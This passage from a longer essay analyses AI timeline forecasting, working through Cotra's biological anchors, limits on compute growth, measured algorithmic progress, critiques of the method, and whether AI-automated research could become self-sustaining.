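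The growth rates can at least be measured. The requirement is much harder to estimate, because no one has built the system in question.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses the term for a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. She assumed the training methods of 2020 and based her estimate on six comparisons with biology, or anchors.

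The lifetime anchor is the smallest. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, to get 10²⁷ FLOP, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had needed 10,000 lifetimes' worth of experience, and human technology often takes far more resources to make than its natural counterpart. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already have afforded, since none had built such a model, and this raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

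The evolution anchor is the largest. It counts all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons:

1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Most of our ancestors in that time were tiny. Cotra takes the nematode, a small worm, as typical, and assumes that its nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second.
3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment, so together they performed 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP per second.
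4. Over the whole period, this comes to 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Today's eight billion people perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second by the same estimate, nearly as much as the worms. But large human populations are so recent that they add little to the total.

Three anchors in between start from a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain. They use the formula

training compute = (FLOP per second of experience) × (horizon in seconds) × (number of horizons needed)

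The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra uses typical horizons of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. A horizon 1,000 times as long requires roughly 1,000 times as much compute, and she called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In the sixth anchor, the model has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

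She left a 10% chance that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough. She thought this unlikely because machine learning had already done far better than evolution on some tasks. If evolution used 10²⁵ FLOP per second, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as 50 seconds of evolution. Runs of about that size have produced models that can write software.

### Closing the gap to the evolution anchor

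As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, the wait is

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 = 14.3 / 0.70 ≈ 20 years

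If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the wait falls to 14.3 / 1.18, or about 12 years, which would end in late 2037.

Neither growth rate can continue for that long without enormous changes. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 700 watts. At that efficiency, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would use more than 600 million years' worth of the world's present electricity production. On the 12-year route, better algorithms reduce the final run to about 1.6 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which would still use about 1,000 years' worth of electricity production.

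### Power, chips, money and time

The limits begin to matter much sooner than that. If the largest known AI data centres, which together have the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, all worked on one training run at full speed for a year, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is a thousand times the largest published estimate for a training run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs will reach that size in a little over four years.

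The supply of chips is growing too, but more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The largest runs can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of that capacity. In 2024, for example, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If compute for its final runs grew fivefold a year while its total research compute grew 3.3-fold, the final runs would use all of it in five to six years.

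Money sets another limit. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which is about $300 billion for the United States. If a run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year, spending would reach this limit in just over five years. After that, growth would depend mainly on cheaper chips. Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every two and a half years, so a fixed budget would buy only about 1.3 times as much each year, and a tenfold increase would take more than eight years.

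Local opposition can slow data-centre construction even when funding is available. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

More chips also do little to shorten a long rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. If each update had to wait for hour-long rollouts, training would take 14 months, and with week-long ones it would take 200 years. Developers can shorten this by having the model learn more from each batch, or by updating it while other rollouts are still running. A simulator can also run faster than real time, and Cotra expected that training with year-long horizons would be practical only if the model ran at thousands of steps per second. Running faster doesn't help when the rollout involves real customers or crops.

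### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Other estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. The table shows how many years closing the gap of 2 × 10¹⁴ would take at each rate.

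| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute doubles every year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 16 | 30 | 81 |
| 3-fold | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 10-fold | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The last column is probably too optimistic, because algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

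C = A × T  or  C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, so that C is 100 under either formula. If researchers raise A to 1,000 without adding compute, the first formula gives 10,000, but the second still gives 100, because under it better algorithms are useless without enough compute. The second formula is extreme, but the evidence points in this direction. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips could slow their discovery as well.

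Millidge has argued that most of what is usually called algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering and more material for later training stages. Filtering may be a one-time gain, since a company eventually runs out of bad text to remove.

### Why Cotra's forecast came out too late

Cotra's model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later measurements. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured gain was about 200%. Overall, her model predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

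Cotra made this mistake largely because she relied on one study of image recognition. The study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and she assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least.

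The next table applies both growth rates to her anchors, starting from the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. This calculation is much simpler than her model, which spread each requirement over a wide range and let growth slow.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
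| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 15% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 20% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the evolution anchor's date by 15 years. The lifetime anchor now looks too low, since effective compute has passed its median without producing anything like a second Industrial Revolution.

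Astral Codex Ten reports that a later version of the model, with corrected inputs, puts the arrival of general intelligence at about 2030. This agrees with many current forecasts but does not confirm the method, because the inputs were corrected in hindsight and no one yet knows whether 2030 is right.

Cotra has revised her views more than once. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful about training with short horizons, and seen faster progress than she expected. In March 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. By the time of Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she also had doubts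 about her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, although that case turned out to be ambiguous.

### Whether biology can predict engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that forecasting the date of human-level AI from computing power was unsound. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Only the available computing power can be read off a graph. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed several years before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

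Yudkowsky also expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as extrapolation in 1900 could not have produced an aeroplane. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change has happened, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. But Yudkowsky's broader point was that either existing methods or a new discovery could bring the date forward, and so far existing methods have done so.

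Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the anchors as bounds rather than exact forecasts. On this reading, the evolution anchor is a rough upper bound on the compute needed. If blind evolution produced general intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers who can copy its results and avoid its waste should need less.

The ceiling of about 10⁴¹ FLOP for repeating evolution in a computer is less secure than it looks, because evolution may have been lucky to produce intelligence. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that observers can only arise where evolution succeeded. If intelligence evolved on just one in a trillion suitable planets, the people on that planet would still find that it had evolved in their own past. Repeating evolution might then take a trillion attempts, or 10⁵³ FLOP. Such extreme luck is less likely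 given that octopuses and crows developed complex behaviour separately from our own ancestors, which suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence were probably not rare accidents. But this is weak evidence about the last steps, which happened only once.

The second problem is that evolution needs an environment, which also takes compute to simulate. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) objects that the 10⁴¹ figure covers only nervous systems. Simulating text or an Atari game takes little compute, but simulating an ocean full of animals that eat each other could take a great deal. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 1,000 times as much compute as simulating its neurons, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁴ FLOP. At fifteenfold annual growth, this adds only two and a half years, but if growth has slowed to doubling every year, it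 adds ten. Engineers could simplify the environment, although they would have to know which details matter.

I would not treat the evolution anchor as a firm upper bound, then, though it remains useful as a very demanding test case.

### Using an inefficient learner to find an efficient one

The wait could be much shorter if AI systems speed up AI research, since even an inefficient learner might discover an efficient one. In Patel's discussion with three researchers, O'Neill described a common version of this argument, in which a company with an AI even 0.1% better than every human researcher can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and their combined work is supposed to overcome every other obstacle.

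Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a process would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stop growing. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They fill in the terms as follows:

1. **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. So 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency, and this term is about 1.
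2. **Capability gained from efficiency.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The value of this term is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the score by about 15 points.
3. **Research effort gained from capability.** This is the unknown. To make the product greater than 1, it has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

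They roughly estimate the third term by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency would bring only about 3.7 times as much research effort, but keeping the process going would take about ten times as much.

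### How much the laboratories' figures show

The companies' own figures for 2026 look more dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues cite several:

- Anthropic reported that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
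- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures are good evidence that AI now does much more of the work, but none of them measures how much faster research is moving. More code does not mean proportionally more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures its spending on coding models rather than their benefits. The test results in the companies' own reports are also mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

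The fourfold estimate comes from the staff's own impressions and is probably too high. It covers only human work, but research also depends on experiments. If staff account for a third of research costs, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

However, the 9% is an average, and the recent rate could be much higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the latest rate would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the first term is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. I think their conclusion is a reasonable best guess, but the available data can't rule out the opposite.

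Even if AI progress becomes self-sustaining, it might soon slow down. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process a million times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. A million copies of a researcher also cannot finish a three-month training run in an afternoon. Phil Trammell's report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), is about this kind of limit.

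Progress toward general intelligence also depends on what the automated researchers get better at. They may find it easiest to improve things that a program can score, such as chip speed or benchmark results. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could accelerate progress in software and mathematics while other abilities lag behind. But a narrow system might still discover a method that learns from little experience, which would have benefits well beyond those fields.

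### Forecasts years or decades apart

Current forecasts also predict different events. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Either event could happen some time before a machine can do most kinds of work.

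Other forecasters extend the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that models would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years if task length kept doubling every 170 days. It also noted that growth in compute would probably start to slow near the end of that period.

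80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025 about early dates for AGI, followed by a sudden move towards them in early 2026. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

Uncertainty about how much effective compute general intelligence needs, and about how fast effective compute will grow, is enough to produce most of the range of forecasts. Suppose one person thinks general intelligence needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and another thinks it needs a billion times. If effective compute keeps growing fifteenfold a year, they will expect general intelligence in about three and eight years, respectively. If growth soon falls to about twofold a year, because budgets level off and good ideas become harder to find, they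 will expect it in about 13 and 30 years.

Someone who thinks present methods will never be enough cannot use this calculation, because the date would then depend on when somebody discovers a better method. There is no reliable growth rate for predicting that.
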